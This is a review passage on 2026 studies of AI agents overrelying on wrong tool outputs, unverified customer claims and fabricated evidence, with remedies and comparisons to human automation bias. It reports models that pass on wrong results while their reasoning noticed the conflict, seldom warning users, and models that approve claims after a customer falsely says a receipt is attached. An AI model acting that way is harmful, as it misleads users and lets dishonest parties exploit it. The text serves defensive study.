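In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with tools that returned plausible but wrong results. The tools were a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. The researchers counted how often a wrong result appeared in the final answer, both across all questions and for those the model answered correctly without the tool.

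| Tool | Wrong results adopted | Wrong results adopted where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II, a monkey, after receiving altered search results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the wrong search results.

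Some of this reliance is sensible. A model that gets 90% of sums right should follow a calculator that is right 99.9% of the time, even though it will then repeat the calculator's rare mistakes. An experiment that corrupts every result includes only cases where the tool is wrong. Reliance is much harder to defend when a result is absurd, yet models adopted 12.6% of search answers that had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

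The reasoning of some models also shows that they detected the conflict. Two Qwen models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong calculation, and usually included the correct value too. Across search and calculation, only 4.2% of the answers that passed on a wrong result included a warning to the user. This pattern resembles the strong form of automation bias.

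*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found the same gap between checking and acting in more than ten million trials with 12 models. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had rejected when asked to judge them separately.

They describe how a model combines its own view with a suggested answer using an equation like the ideal observer's:

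final log-odds = w × earlier log-odds + effect of the suggestion

An ideal reasoner would use w = 1, but the nine models tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in arithmetic. For example, suppose a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. The model's initial log-odds for 127 are 2.0, and this output shifts them by 1.5 towards 137. An ideal reasoner would then give 137 a probability of 38%. With w = 0.4, the log-odds for 127 become 0.4 × 2.0 − 1.5 = −0.7, and the probability of 137 rises to 67%.

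All nine models gave their earlier answers less weight when a suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user. They also followed a user more often if the message attributed the number to a calculator than if it presented the number as the user's belief. Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap for calculations. Models adopted 40.2% of wrong outputs from a tool but 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs, although the models' access to the tool also differed between these conditions. They found no such gap for web search. Kawada and Kellis point out that a model can't tell where a message came from by reading it, so anyone who can write text where the tool's output appears gets the tool's influence.

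An agent can agree closely with a tool without overtrusting it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had small Qwen2.5 agents classify research papers with help from a neural network that used the citations between the papers. The largest agent gave the network's answer about 98% of the time, although the network was right on only 30% to 71% of papers, depending on the group. But without tools the agent was right on only 16% to 42%, so copying was usually its best option. In one group, agents with a simple look-up of related papers beat the network by 81% to 71%, but the agents that copied the network lacked that look-up. Better evidence of overtrust is that in 83% of cases the agent read the network's answer and never requested the score that flags likely errors.

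### A receipt that nobody attached

Agents that approve requests also have to deal with claims from people who want a particular answer. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 130 requests, such as insurance claims and refunds, that the written rules clearly required the reviewer to deny. Each lacked exactly one item, such as a receipt. The model received the rules, a fact sheet labelled verified, and a customer's note labelled unverified.

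In one case, a customer claimed for a stand mixer and twelve plates broken by a falling kitchen cabinet, and the fact sheet recorded no proof of ownership. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the claim. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, though none was, and the model approved the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt". When a fresh copy of the claim included the same message as its only note, the model denied the claim because the receipt was unverified.

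The researchers tested four families of models, most with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of seven settings. In their closest comparison, the same words came either inside the original request or as a separate message after a neutral reply. Models approved more often when the words came separately in six of the seven settings, by 5 to 22 percentage points in five of them and by 43 in the sixth. A repeat of the test reproduced the gap in four settings. When both versions also carried the same label, the gap remained in three.

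Arguments, emotional appeals and insults without new facts raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points. The wrong approvals came more from models failing to track who had established a fact than from pressure. One reason may be that a later message seems to update the records. When a line stated that the verified facts had not changed after the customer's latest message, no significant gap remained in six of the seven settings. The line also reduced approvals of claims in fresh requests, so correcting the timing doesn't fully explain its effect.

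GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, approved none of the 130 requests in any condition. The test favored it, because it had helped select the cases by confirming that each deserved a denial. Still, the result suggests that a capable model can distinguish a customer's claims from verified facts.

### Invented evidence and unanswerable questions

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, gave seven models 4,800 false news claims with fabricated supporting evidence. The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The evidence raised their ratings by 93% on average. GPT-5's average rating for the hardest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. In 29% of cases, the models also switched from cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, to riskier advice.

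Experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so many people might have believed it too. Believing a claim more after reading a credible report is also reasonable if most such reports are true. The change in advice is more worrying, because a model that can't check a report can still recommend waiting.

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models questions that no evidence could settle, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question and 54.0% of the time when also given a full panel of market indicators.

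In a separate comparison, models answered 37.6% of the time with a panel of real indicators, 36.8% with a panel on which every number was invented, and 24.5% with a sparser panel. Even the real indicators could barely help with the question, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1, like that of the photograph of macadamia nuts. Three Claude models accounted for almost all of the fuller panel's effect. Four models never answered, and three nearly always did.

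The models that answered were not necessarily overconfident. The panel had much more effect on what the models did than on the probabilities they stated, which were on average only 7.7 points from 50% even with the full panel. If Aggarwal had counted only answers at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full panel would have been 7.5%, not 54.0%. It is fairly honest to tell a client that the chance is 52% when the outcome is a coin flip. But the answers that models gave with the full panel were slightly worse than always answering 50%, so an agent would have had no good reason to trade on them.

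### Separate checks and other remedies

Asking a model to be careful while it decides has not worked reliably. In *Trusting the Tool*, rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 64% to 82% when the assurances were false. But the researchers had chosen this wording because it performed best of four on the same functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note didn't help, even though the line contradicted the false note.

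Having the model check every claim against the code in a separate call before the audit worked better. The audit prompt then listed the refuted claims as contradicted by the code. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. In earlier trials, deleting the refuted claims without mentioning them gave only about half the benefit of listing them. The logic puzzles showed that a model can reject an answer in one call and adopt it in another, so the call that makes the decision has to include the result of the check.

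Yao and colleagues recommend a similar separation for customer requests. A receipt should enter the fact sheet only after another system has confirmed that it exists, so that the reviewing model never has to judge whether the customer's claim is true.

Researchers have also tried versions of several remedies that others had tested on people.

| Remedy | Source | Result in models |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | *Trusting the Tool* | Detection under false assurances rose by only 5 points, but true notes became slightly more useful |
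| Instruct the operator to verify | Yang and colleagues | Adoption of wrong results fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations |
| Label the source's reliability | Yang and colleagues | Adoption of wrong search results fell from 75.4% to 70.3% with the label "Low" |
| Warn that the customer's claims are unverified | Yao and colleagues | Wrong approvals after a denial fell to 5.2% or less in three of four model families |
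| Ask first whether the question is answerable | Aggarwal | Answers to unanswerable questions fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, compared with 47.6% for an instruction to be thorough |

The warning about unverified claims also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less likely to approve requests it should have approved. When it answered without reasoning, it approved 77% of requests in which the fact sheet confirmed the missing item, down from 86% without the warning.

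Retraining has had limited success. The largest reduction Yang and colleagues achieved was under five points, and it came with some loss of accuracy on correct results. Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins and jars, and it then declined every unanswerable question in the original test. The training failed when the required answer format left no room for reasoning.

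None of these studies tested accountability or a lighter workload.

### From human operators to AI agents

The main argument for applying findings about people to AI agents is that both must decide whether a usually reliable source is worth checking. But similar behaviour can have different causes in people and agents, so a remedy that works for people may not work for agents.

| Cause in people | Possible counterpart in models | Where they differ |
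|---|---|---|
| Workload and fatigue | Limits on reasoning or on the number of tool calls | A model doesn't tire during a shift, and its operator can pay for more checks |
| Limited attention | Reasoning that moves on once a note reports a check | A model receives the whole input and can often refute the note when asked |
| Accountability to others | Training that rewards agreement with users | A model faces no blame or dismissal |
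| Long experience of a reliable aid | Thresholds tuned to usual cases, in which tools are right and photographs are real | A deployed model may not learn from its own mistakes |
| Distance from the object | No access to the physical object | A person can sometimes ask to see the broken vase |

The proposed causes of overtrust in models are hypotheses. *Trusting the Tool* mentions training that rewards agreement as one possible reason models accept assurances, but its experiments can't separate this from the simpler explanation that an assurance gives the model a reason to stop looking.

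In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) used eight language models from 2024 to repeat experiments on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm more than a human expert. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy, as people do. They then saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and had to bet on one of the two predictors. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. But in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, the models were significantly more likely to bet on the better predictor when it was the algorithm.

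The researchers repeated the work in January 2026 with newer models. The ratings were close to neutral and more often favoured the algorithm, and the preference in the bets had shrunk. A model's tendency may disappear with the next release, whereas a human tendency measured in the 1990s probably still exists. A model's stated trust is also a poor guide to its reliance.

Errors also spread differently among AI agents than among people. Two radiologists may disagree about a doubtful scan, but every copy of a model tends to make the same mistake, so a dishonest customer who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that an agent can carry a wrong judgement into execution, evaluation and replanning.

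Of the remedies for overtrust in people, changes to procedure seem most likely to transfer to AI agents. A developer can write software that makes no decision until a separate check has run, whereas a hospital can't guarantee that a tired reader has searched the whole mammogram. Remedies that work through a person's motives, such as the threat of blame, have no obvious equivalent for agents.

### From written claims to submitted images

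These findings would apply to a customer's photographs only if a model treats a picture much as it treats a written claim. This varies by model, since some favour images over text and others do the reverse. If a model does treat the two alike, a photograph sent with a refund claim would act like a false assurance, because it suggests a requirement has already been met. The models that accepted nearly all of the best synthetic photographs fit this prediction, but a high threshold for calling a picture fake would produce the same result.

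The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 medical study by Ahmed and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, in which vision-language models abandoned correct answers after a user presented a forged prescription. For one model, stating in the system prompt that the documents were synthetic reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Separate verification also needs evidence to check the claim against. A model can refute a false note about code by reading the code, but it can't inspect a customer's vase. A separate call could compare the photograph with the order, the product's construction, a provenance record or a code printed on the parcel. If none of these is available, checking the same photograph again will probably repeat the first mistake.

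"Overreliance", the word Yang and colleagues use, is a safer term for all this than "automation bias" because it covers both tools and customers and describes only what the model did. As a description of behaviour, "automation bias" fits a model that repeats a wrong calculation after computing the right answer, but not one that accepts a customer's claim about a receipt, because the customer isn't an automated aid. The term also suggests human causes such as fatigue and mental shortcuts, which nobody has shown in models. Kawada and Kellis call the harm that wrong suggestions do to capable models an "analogue" of automation bias.
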